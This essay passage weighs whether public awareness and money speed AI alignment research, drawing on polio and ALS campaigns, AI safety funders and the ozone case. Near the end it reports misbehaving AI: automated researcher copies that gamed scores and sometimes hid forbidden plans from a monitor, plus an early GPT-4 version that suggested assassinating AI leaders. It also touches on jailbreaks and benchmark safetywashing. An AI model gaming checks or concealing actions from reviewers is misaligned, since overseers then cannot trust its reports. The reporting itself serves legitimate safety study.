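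*Common Enemies* (Best 2019) attributes the success of mainstream disease campaigns partly to their avoiding fights with business. Many of them sought awareness and research money and focused much less on preventing disease. Alignment research shares this advantage, because funding it is a similarly uncontroversial request, and AI companies even contribute money.

Research lobbying can also just move money around. The Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012) described NIH funding as close to a zero-sum game, in which cervical cancer and sickle cell anaemia lost out to diseases with better lobbyists. Best herself later became more optimistic, arguing in *Budget Battles* (2019) that disease lobbying rarely became a zero-sum game and succeeded most when the NIH budget was growing. She thinks the budget would have been smaller without the campaigns, though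 this is hard to test. Whether lobbying adds money or only moves it matters less for alignment than for medicine as a whole, because money taken from another field would still pay for alignment research.

### Polio: seventeen years of dimes

The March of Dimes, which funded the polio vaccine, is the best-known case of a public campaign paying for a cure or vaccine. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The March of Dimes campaign for a polio vaccine offers a model* (2026) recommends its approach to Americans who want to restore faith in science after recent cuts to federal research.

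The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis began in 1938 with the backing of President Franklin Roosevelt, whose paralysis was attributed to polio. It asked ordinary people for small sums, and health officials encouraged the donations. By the mid-1950s, 70% of urban Americans had given money to fight the disease, according to Best. *Polio Can Be Conquered* (Rogers 2006) describes how pamphlets and inspirational stories in the 1940s and 1950s popularised the belief that scientific research was the best way to fight disease.

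Scientists had identified the poliovirus in 1908, but they were not ready to make a vaccine when the foundation started. Two polio vaccine trials had failed in the 1930s, when there were few established models for running a field study, as *Pearl Kendrick, Grace Eldering, and the Pertussis Vaccine* points out. In the late 1940s, John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins grew the virus in tissue culture. Henry (2019), in *Etymologia*, credits this breakthrough with opening the way for vaccine research. Jonas Salk's vaccine was licensed in 1955, about seven years later.

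The foundation had also helped pay for the tissue-culture work, so it wasn't just luck that the donors' money arrived when the science was ready. The public had been giving for about ten years by the time of that work, and there was still no vaccine.

Publicity also brought in people willing to take part in trials. *The clinical trials on gamma globulin for polio* (Mawdsley, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers enrolled more than 55,000 healthy children to test whether a blood product could prevent paralysis. They advertised the experiment heavily, and so many eager parents came that the researchers struggled to control it and then concealed the extent of the problems. The experience influenced the trial of Salk's vaccine, which started in 1954 and involved over 1.8 million children. In April 1955 the evaluators reported that the vaccine was about 90% effective against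 paralytic polio, according to *Controversies in Selecting Nobel Laureates*.

The campaign created only some of this concern. *Epidemics to eradication* records that paralytic cases in the United States peaked at more than 21,000 in 1952, and parents would have been frightened anyway. The foundation turned their fear into a steady income for research. Once the virus could be grown in tissue culture, somebody would probably have made a vaccine eventually, so the donations mostly made it arrive sooner. Even a few years mattered a great deal, because thousands of children were at risk every summer. They could matter even more for AI risk, where a solution is useless if it comes too late.

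### ALS: eight weeks of ice water

In the summer of 2014, over 17 million people posted videos on Facebook for the Ice Bucket Challenge, most of which showed someone being drenched in ice water. The challenge raised money to fight amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys nerve cells in the brain and spinal cord and usually kills within five years of diagnosis. Fortune (2016) reported that the ALS Association, an American charity, received $115 million in eight weeks and devoted 67% of it to research.

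Awareness almost certainly brought the money in this case, since nothing else happened that summer to explain it. Before the Challenge, the association had spent about $6 million a year on research projects, and the donations allowed it to raise its annual research funding by 187%, according to ALS Association's *New report shows significant increases in ALS research spending* (2019). The NIH also increased its ALS spending, from $39 million in 2013 to an expected $55 million or so in 2017, a rise of 41%. Its total budget grew by only about a sixth over the same years, so the Challenge may have contributed to this increase too, though a new discovery could have had the same effect.

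Some of the money led to discoveries. RTI International, a research organisation that evaluated the Challenge, found that researchers funded by the association had discovered five new genes connected to ALS. In 2019 the money also helped a team in San Diego identify STMN2, a gene that its leader considers among the most promising targets for treatment. But an independent team at Harvard found it at the same time, according to National Geographic, so the field would have had STMN2 without the San Diego work. In RTI's survey, 84% of ALS researchers who responded said that the association's support had accelerated their work quite a bit or very much, though they may be biased because their field had just received a large sum.

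The best-known treatment that the Challenge supported failed. Two students at Brown University came up with the drug, AMX0035, in a dorm room in 2013, according to the ALS Association. In 2016 the association put $2.2 million of the donations into developing it and into a phase 2 trial, a fairly small test of whether a drug seems to work. The results were promising. In a follow-up, patients who had taken the drug from the start lived an average of 6.5 months longer than those who had started on a placebo, according to the International Alliance of ALS/MND Associations.

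Patients' groups then sent the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more than 50,000 signatures asking it to approve the drug. In 2022 members of the public sent over 14,000 emails in a campaign organised by the ALS Association (2022). The FDA's outside advisers voted 7–2 in favour, according to the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation, and the agency approved the drug on 29 September 2022, before the larger phase 3 trial had finished. That trial had 664 participants and found no significant benefit. In April 2024 the manufacturer announced that it was withdrawing the drug from the American and Canadian markets (NeurologyLive, *Amylyx Pharmaceuticals Discontinues AMX0035 After Failing Primary End Point*, 2024).

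The ALS Association (2024) stands by its campaign for early approval. It argues that at worst patients took a safe drug that didn't work, whereas if the drug had worked, waiting would have meant losing two years of treatment. This is a reasonable gamble for people with a fatal disease, but the association leaves out the price, which was about $158,000 a year before discounts. AMX0035 received only about 2% of the Challenge's money, so its failure is weak evidence about the Challenge as a whole.

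The two campaigns differed in how long they lasted and in how much scientists knew. Polio had a single known cause, vaccines already worked against other viruses, and anyone could count the paralysed children in each group. For most ALS patients nobody knew the cause, so researchers had to spend much of the money on finding something to treat. A burst of donations can pay for that search without guaranteeing that it succeeds.

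Alignment research looks more like ALS research in 2014 than polio research in 1954, because researchers disagree about which failures are most likely and have no agreed measure of progress. ALS researchers could give a drug to several hundred people and learn that it didn't work, and the harm was limited to those who had hoped it would. But if a safety method fails on a very powerful AI system, there may be no chance to try another.

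### Who has paid for AI safety

The first large grant programme in AI safety was funded by private donors, not a public campaign. In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks. That July, the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, with some of the money coming from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in summer 2014, and the book had persuaded him, or at least strengthened a worry he already had. Later in 2015, he helped to found OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Based on a comparison in Pirate Wires (2026), he contributed about $40 million to it.

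Governments became interested in 2023. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). That November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and launched its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

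The institute's first money came before the statement, although the institute itself came afterwards and so seems to be a result of it. In April 2023 the government promised £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. At that point it wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt AI as well as make it safe. The most likely reason for the money is ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier.

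The warnings probably did more to change what the taskforce spent its money on. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of the three companies in late May. In June his government put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently published an essay against the race to build "God-like AI". By the time of the summit, testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities had become a central part of the taskforce's work. This happened mostly because scientists and executives persuaded a few ministers. The headlines may still have mattered, since it seems less strange for a prime minister to talk about human extinction when newspapers are already discussing it.

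The institute later began funding outside research through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with a little over £15 million (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By 20 February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had awarded its first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, several charities, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

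Both public concern and company interest seem to have played a part. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the minister for AI called trust one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI and said that alignment research tackled it directly. On this account, public worry helps bring in research money because ministers want people to use AI, and worried people don't. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives a different reason for the company's contribution, that no single organisation can make very advanced AI safe. The company also has an interest in safer products and in looking responsible. Looking responsible matters more when customers and officials are worried, so it's hard to separate company interest from public awareness.

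Other company grants are more closely tied to the donor's business. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per grant for safety research on models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. The company had recently released two such models. It pays the grants in credits for its product Tinker. This probably costs the company less than paying cash, and it introduces researchers to the product.

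These sums are small beside those from Coefficient Giving. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

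Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to produce more rigorous evidence that an AI system is aligned, partly by using AI to do the research. In July 2026 Resolution announced that it would receive $108 million, plus another $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing power. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, the full $160 million is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving, the only funder for now, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. It took 12 days to approve another grant, which gave the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

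Coefficient Giving doesn't cite public opinion as a reason for the increase. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking writes that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, citing rapid technical progress, AI companies' revenue and personal experience of using AI. Another reason is that new donors may soon appear, and the field should be ready to use their money. Coefficient Giving's commitments will have grown about sixfold in two years, while public concern was about the same in 2026 as in 2023. As with the growth in research papers, AI progress explains the timing better than public concern does.

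The new donors may not need a public campaign either. Resolution expects the next wave of money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. If so, the success of AI companies will fund much of the research into making their products safe, and a slowdown in AI development could give researchers more time but reduce their donors' wealth.

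Earlier outreach helped convince Moskovitz, Tuna and Musk, and many of the future donors at Anthropic presumably joined because they had already heard the arguments about AI risk. Telling another ten million people would not have had the same effect.

A billion dollars a year is a lot for a field with perhaps a few thousand full-time workers, but very little compared with spending on AI itself. Roussel and colleagues mention that the Chinese company Alibaba announced investments of over $53 billion alongside its plan for superintelligence. It planned to spend this over three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is roughly 18 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Much of Alibaba's money will go to ordinary data centres, and the safety figure leaves out other donors and whatever AI companies spend on alignment. But correcting for both would hardly close the gap, since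 Alibaba is only one of several large companies building such systems.

Ordinary people might fill part of this gap. The 6% of registered voters who ranked AI among their top two issues number about 10 million, and if each gave $10, they would raise roughly $100 million. That is close to what the Ice Bucket Challenge raised and about a tenth of what one foundation expects to commit in 2026. But most of these voters have worries about AI other than extinction, so they might well prefer to give to something else. A campaign could also win donations from people who care less, as the Challenge did, but it would have to succeed every year to matter as much as existing donors.

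Public research budgets are much larger than philanthropic ones. The NIH was spending nearly $30 billion a year when Hegde and Sampat studied it, about 30 times Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026. If public concern led a government to spend a tenth of the NIH's figure on alignment, it would exceed everything philanthropists now give to the field. The disease studies suggest that this would take organised groups with a specific request, and preferably a research budget that was already growing.

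## Whether more people and money bring a solution closer

The toy model of effort and time counted only effective research effort. It did not specify how much of that effort an extra researcher or an extra million dollars adds. People who disagree about this usually also disagree about how difficult problems get solved.

In one picture, research is like a lottery in which every researcher holds a ticket. If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of finding the key idea, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

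$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. With 200 people, it rises to 87%. On this view, even mediocre recruits are worth having, because nobody can tell beforehand who will succeed.

On the other view, only a few people understand the problem well enough to make progress, and newcomers slow them down. Suppose a senior researcher gives up one day in five to supervise two beginners. To make up for the lost day, each beginner has to produce a tenth of what she would in a full week. If she is more than ten times as productive as each of them, the field loses until they have learned enough to work alone. Every field gives up some research time to train newcomers, but this is harder to justify if only three years remain to solve the problem.

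### Prize contests and drug trials

Some of the best evidence for the lottery picture comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to scientific problems, most of which their own laboratories have failed to solve. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examined 166 problems that 26 firms had posted there for up to 80,000 registered scientists. About 14,700 people opened at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted a solution, and 59 won a prize. The winners solved 49 problems, or 30%. Solved problems drew an average of 16.8 submissions, compared with 7.0 for unsolved ones. This fits the lottery picture, though easy problems probably also attract more entrants.

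Entrants from outside a problem's field did well. In a survey, 320 entrants rated how far the problem was from their own field on a scale from 1 to 7, and each additional point was associated with about a 3% higher chance of winning. This estimate is uncertain because only 39 of them were winners. Jeppesen and Lakhani also mention a physicist who used electromagnetism to solve a chemical engineering problem that had stumped a firm.

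These outsiders had little in common with the audience of a mass campaign. About 65% had a doctorate. The winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for the other entrants. Nearly three-quarters of the winners built on existing solutions, their own or other people's.

The contests also depended on firms being able to recognise a good answer. An earlier contest met this condition. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, found one, although Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, had expected the answer to come from astronomy. Parliament had fixed in advance how accurate a method had to be, so a sea voyage could show whether a clock was good enough, but alignment has no equivalent test.

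The closest comparison for the effect of money is drug research. In *Does Targeted, Disease‐Specific Public Research Funding Influence Pharmaceutical Innovation?*, Blume-Kohout (2012) found that 10% more NIH funding for a disease led to about 4.5% more drugs entering phase I trials, the first tests in people, after a lag of up to 12 years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that permanently cutting the NIH's funding of outside preclinical research by 10% would lead to about 4.5% fewer new drugs, or two fewer a year, with the full effect only in the third decade (Healthcare Economist, 2025). The office may have relied on some of the same research, so the two figures aren't necessarily independent.

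On these estimates, results grow less than half as fast as money. If alignment research behaved the same way, a sixfold rise in spending, which Coefficient Giving expects over two years, would supply about 2.3 times the effective effort. In the toy model, that adds 12 percentage points to the chance of a solution, compared with 26 for six times the effort. It is risky to apply a result about 10% changes in spending to a sixfold rise. A drug that enters a trial may also never become a cure, as with AMX0035, which got much further and still failed.

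The lag between funding and results should worry anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years. But it may be much shorter for alignment than for medicine, because some experiments on language models take hours, while a new drug needs years of laboratory and animal work before it can be tested in people.

### What happens when a field gets crowded

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects and the 1.8 billion citations among them. They found that citations become more concentrated in the top papers as a subject grows. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The list of the 50 most-cited papers also changed much less from year to year in large subjects. Chu and Evans think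 that overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by how it relates to well-known papers, which discourages authors from writing anything too unfamiliar.

They also measured how often papers were disruptive, meaning that later work tended to cite them without citing the older papers they built on.

| Papers a year in the subject | Share that are disruptive | Share in the top 5% for disruption | Implied number in the top 5% |
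|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The last column, which multiplies the number of papers by the share in the top 5%, keeps rising even as the share falls. A hundred times as many papers came with about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, so each additional paper added less, but new ideas did not stop altogether. Chu and Evans can't rule out other causes, such as subjects maturing as they grow, though size still mattered after they allowed for the passage of time.

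It isn't obvious which row describes AI safety. The main machine-learning conferences have accepted about 1,000 safety papers for 2026, which suggests the top row, but those papers compete for reviewers with eleven times as many papers on other topics.

Money can also fail to change scientists' research direction very much. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH calls for proposals on chosen subjects to estimate what it takes to make a scientist change direction. In an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that a change of one standard deviation would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, and described a change of that size as qualitatively small. The figure may have changed before publication. According to the American Economic Association, a call's similarity to a scientist's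 earlier work mattered much more than the money on offer.

If machine-learning researchers behave like this, a large increase in safety funding will mostly pay for the safety research closest to what they already do. Getting scientists to change direction may cost even more than Myers estimated. He measured how similar a grant call was to a scientist's past work by how much of the call's terminology appeared in their abstracts, as the American Council on Science and Health explains. Someone who won a grant by relabelling their research, as many of the academics Hobbhahn met were inclined to do, would wrongly appear to have changed topic. However, Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

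Fast growth causes a different problem when it stops. Congress roughly doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then held it almost flat. Universities had expanded in the meantime, so more scientists competed for each grant. The NIH once funded 60% of applications and now funds 10%, according to Statecraft, which interviewed a former official who ran the NIH's external funding. That decline took much longer than the doubling and its aftermath, so the doubling explains only part of it. Alignment groups that expand using grants from Coefficient Giving's growing budget would face similar competition if that budget levelled off, and their researchers would spend more time writing applications.

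### Why progress in alignment is hard to count

Jeppesen and Lakhani could measure results by counting solved problems, and Blume-Kohout could do so by counting drugs. Alignment researchers can use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing AI systems, but a better score doesn't always mean a safer system.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) showed one way safety scores can mislead. It combined many language models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of general capability, then compared that measure with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores rose closely with general capability, so a company could report a better safety score just by building a more capable model, without doing any safety research. Scores on some benchmarks, such as those for resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into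 breaking its rules), were much less closely related to capability.

Researchers can address this problem by comparing a model with itself before and after safety training. They still need to know whether good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in use. In 2026 Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models and found that its audits before release had not indicated misalignment that severe. It has since added tests, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot complete by permitted means, but it concedes that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

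Adding researchers helps less when the tests for safety methods are unreliable. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposed methods work, and the available tests pass all 5 but also pass 5% of the other 95. About ten methods pass, and about half of those don't work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of good methods, but developers still can't tell which of the methods that pass actually work.

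Researchers also disagree about what would count as progress. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, one of those interviewed, recalled that many people once expected it to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. If the first human-level AI is very different from language models, much of today's research on them may not apply to it. Two of the seven said, in effect, that people should work on language models however likely that is, because nobody can study a system that doesn't exist yet.

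The experts also differed on the danger itself. Seven accepted, at least to some degree, that a misaligned AI might take over, while two explicitly disagreed. Some of these views will have changed since, given how much language models have improved. The sample probably understates the disagreement, because McLean couldn't interview anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older organisation that is very pessimistic about current methods.

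### Easy topics and hard ones

Some people in the field complain that newcomers choose problems that yield easy results. A student who needs a publication within a year will look for a failure that already appears in small models and has a benchmark to measure it. A problem that nobody knows how to state precisely is a poor choice for that student, even if it matters more. The conference papers are consistent with this complaint, since far more of them concern interpretability or robustness than deception or control.

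The usual reply is that nobody knows which topics will matter, so a broad field is a hedge. Suppose five different approaches each have an independent 10% chance of working if someone pursues them properly. A field that pursues all five has a 41% chance of success, compared with 10% if everyone works on the same approach, however many people the field recruits.

But this is an argument for breadth, which growth doesn't automatically bring. If Myers's scientists are a good guide, newcomers from machine learning will keep working on the topics they already know, and the field will grow without becoming much broader. Funders can counter this by funding people from other fields, as Coefficient Giving hopes to do with its institute for mathematicians. The popular topics are still useful. For example, robustness helps protect against misuse, and interpretability might one day reveal a deceptive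 system.

### How alignment research can add to the danger

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how alignment research could increase the risk from AI, which would be worse than wasted effort. A system that does what its developer wants is more useful as well as safer, so alignment research can speed up AI development, either by making existing systems better research tools or by producing insights that also improve capability. Successful research may also make people feel safer than they are and discourage other precautions. If a developer has bad intentions, alignment can help them carry those intentions out.

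Training a model to help its users can have the same drawback. Guest and colleagues cite an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. When a tester played a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some of them. OpenAI did not intend to release that version.

Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system becomes safe enough for a company to release but not safe enough for everyone else. For example, releasing a system might be worth $1 billion, all of which goes to the company, while an accident would cost the company $20 billion and the world as a whole $100 billion. If the chance of an accident is 10%, the company's expected loss is $2 billion, so it keeps the system in the laboratory. If alignment researchers then reduce the chance to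 2%, the company's expected loss falls to $400 million and it releases the system. The world takes on an expected loss of $2 billion for a benefit of $1 billion, so the research has made the system safer but left people worse off than when it was too dangerous for the company to release.

Guest and colleagues still expect the benefits of alignment research to outweigh these problems if funders take care. They advise public funders to favour work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it improves the product, since companies will fund product improvements anyway. That advice matters more as funding grows, because a funder with a small budget can choose only the projects with the best ratio, while one who has to spend a billion dollars will have to accept worse ones.

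### What AI researchers do to the value of human ones

Recruiting people will matter less if AI systems can do the research. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) introduced that experiment in April. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described a broader experiment that Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran during a fellowship at Anthropic. They chose ten known failures, including deception, hallucination, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs).

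For each failure, five copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the copies then read one another's results and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks so that a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. Because every method started from the same model, no copy could raise its score by using a bigger one, the weakness that Ren and colleagues had exposed.

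According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark the copies had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the copies overtook the humans after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the AI methods closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six researchers' ideas averaged 20%.

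This comparison favors the AI. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic puts the AI's advantage on deception at 20% when it is compared with the best human idea rather than the average. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest, and they point out that researchers at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

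The methods may also have done more damage than the headline result suggests. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly harmed a model's general abilities, but their samples were too small to detect drops below about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the model somewhat worse at following instructions, and on five failures the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Sampling noise could explain any one of these drops, but it is a less convincing explanation for all ten.

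The copies sometimes cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because a copy had retrained the same model hoping to get a better score by luck. In eight cases, a copy tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but Chen and colleagues warn that these models were not trying hard to avoid detection, and future ones might.

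Even so, an AI researcher cost only about $4 an hour in fees, compared with $150 for a human. Running all five copies for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day, though the $960 excludes the cost of the chips. A newcomer who would have spent a year improving scores on familiar failures would probably now add much less beyond what AI could do, which is a problem for programmes that train people for this work.

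The copies tried fewer distinct approaches than one would expect from their number. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique. When Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from human ideas, those runs did no better than 30 in which the AI chose its own direction. The study therefore gives little support to the hope that a person with a really different approach would still be valuable.

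All of this concerns failures that a benchmark can measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some dangerous failures may have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to test. Others might appear only after an AI system has worked independently for days, so each attempt at a fix would take days instead of half an hour. People still have to find such failures, decide which measurements to trust, and check the work of AI systems that do research and may be deceiving them. These tasks need experience and judgement, which the field already lacks and new recruits take years to acquire. Money, by contrast, can now buy some research labour immediately, but only for problems where people know how to score the results.

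## Whether public pressure makes companies and governments pay for fixes

A company has little reason to repair a fault that costs it nothing. The fault can become expensive if customers buy from someone else, voters elect people who will ban or tax the product, or courts order the company to compensate victims. The company may then pay engineers to look for a safe version.

A company under public pressure may find a cheaper way to relieve it than fixing the problem. Suppose public anger over a fault will cost a manufacturer $40 million a year for five years, and $60 million of research has an even chance of removing the fault in time to avoid the whole loss. The research saves $100 million on average, so it is worth paying for. But if $10 million of advertising and lobbying has the same chance of ending the anger, the manufacturer will probably try that first.

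Public pressure can work through purchases or through law. Customers can act within weeks and need nobody's permission, but they have to notice the fault and have something else to buy. A competitor that ignores the problem can undercut everyone who fixes it. A law binds that competitor too, so companies can spend money on safety without losing business to rivals that don't. But laws are slow, and industries can block them. Courts usually require an identifiable victim and a harm that has already happened, so they are of little use against the risk of extinction.

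### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used these cheap, stable gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam.

Customers and consumer brands reacted before the federal government did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other large companies followed. Their decisions threatened up to a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, the world's largest producer. According to a US Environmental Protection Agency press release, *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), sprays released 511 million pounds of these gases in 1973 and about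 300 million in 1977, a fall of some 40% before the federal ban took effect.

Customers weren't the only cause of that decline, since manufacturers could also see regulation coming. Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975, and federal agencies proposed a national phase-out in October 1976, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Still, the public was ahead of the official scientific advice. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the chemists' theory but recommended postponing regulation.

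CFC sprays were easy to replace because a pump or a roll-on deodorant did the same job without new chemistry. Refrigerators and air conditioners needed a different gas. DuPont's scientists had identified several candidates by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while CFCs were still on sale. Public interest faded once the sprays were gone. The EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, but industry resisted them, and around 1981 the manufacturers stopped researching substitutes. By the middle of the decade, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the earlier fall in CFC use.

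In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which revived public attention. The following year DuPont publicly backed international limits on CFCs. Its own scientists had concluded that growing production would significantly reduce ozone, and its managers expected strict American rules if the company did nothing. They also saw a way to make money, because CFCs had become a low-margin product, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals could make them. As Maxwell and Briscoe point out, only government intervention could create a market at that price.

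In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC production and use over roughly a decade and to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs, three weeks after its chairman had said it did not intend to stop production, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

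Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, measured the Montreal Protocol's effect on research. She counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes, and compared them with counts for other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987, patents on the substitutes were few and not increasing. Afterwards, patents per substitute rose by about 400% and articles by more than 500%.

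These figures are probably too high, because about 40% of the patents mentioned more than one substitute and so were counted more than once. When Dugoua treated the 14 substitutes as a single group, the increases were still 135% for patents and 177% for articles. Private companies filed 96% of the patents, and she knows of no government programme that paid for such research, so in this case the law made industry pay for it.

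Dugoua found that patents on the substitutes rose gradually after governments signed the agreement, and that 87% of the firms that filed them after 1987 had filed none before. This suggests that companies hadn't already found the substitutes and kept them secret until there was a market, because they would probably have rushed to patent them as soon as the agreement was signed. One newcomer was Petroferm, a small Florida company whose chemist had mostly worked on petroleum, as The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* reported at the time. The molecules were already known, but companies had to learn how to make them cheaply, whether they were toxic, and how to adapt existing equipment to them.

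### What awareness did before the law

Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* sets out the conventional story of the ozone layer, in which scientists became certain, the public demanded action, governments signed a treaty, and the treaty led to the invention of substitutes. Historians and policy analysts still argue about the lessons of the case.

Dugoua's patent counts support the last step of this account but show little sign that awareness produced research on its own. The 1970s campaign changed what Americans bought but had no visible effect on patents for the 14 substitutes. She chose chemicals for refrigeration, foam and cleaning, so she could have missed some work on new spray propellants. She also looked separately at six substitutes that consumers never encounter, such as those used in industrial cleaning. Patents for almost all of these also rose sharply after 1987,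 which suggests companies were not mainly responding to worried shoppers.

This test can't rule out that awareness had an effect through politics. The ozone hole made voters care, and it is hard to imagine the Montreal Protocol without it. Other events also mattered, including President Reagan's decision to overrule his own administration and approve the agreement, which some people have linked to his own skin cancer removals. It would be overconfident to treat any one of these as the cause, but public alarm probably made the treaty more likely, and the treaty led to the research.

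Treaties may also have little effect of their own. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that countries sign environmental agreements mainly when complying is cheap, so they would have done most of what the agreements require anyway. Dugoua replies that in 1987 the parties only expected the cuts to be affordable, and that companies still had to do the research that made them so. That research allowed governments to agree to a complete ban through amendments in 1990 and 1992. A modest but binding rule can therefore lead to a stricter one, as long as the industry believes it can meet the first.

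### Cleaner cars

The ozone case suggests that customers' purchases do little to spur research, but they may do more where companies compete hard for customers. *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 7,060 firms in the car industry. It argues that a firm whose product is the same as its rivals' can compete only on price. If customers care about pollution, the firm can avoid competing only on price by making a cleaner car, so green customers and strong competition should reinforce each other.

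Researchers compared the periods 1998–2002 and 2008–2012 in 25 countries, using surveys that asked people whether they would accept higher taxes, higher prices or a lower income to protect the environment. They estimated which countries' attitudes mattered to a firm from where it had filed patents in earlier decades. When a firm's exposure to green attitudes rose by one standard deviation, its clean patents, such as those for electric cars, tended to grow 16% faster than its patents for combustion engines. The difference was 20% where competition was one standard deviation stronger.

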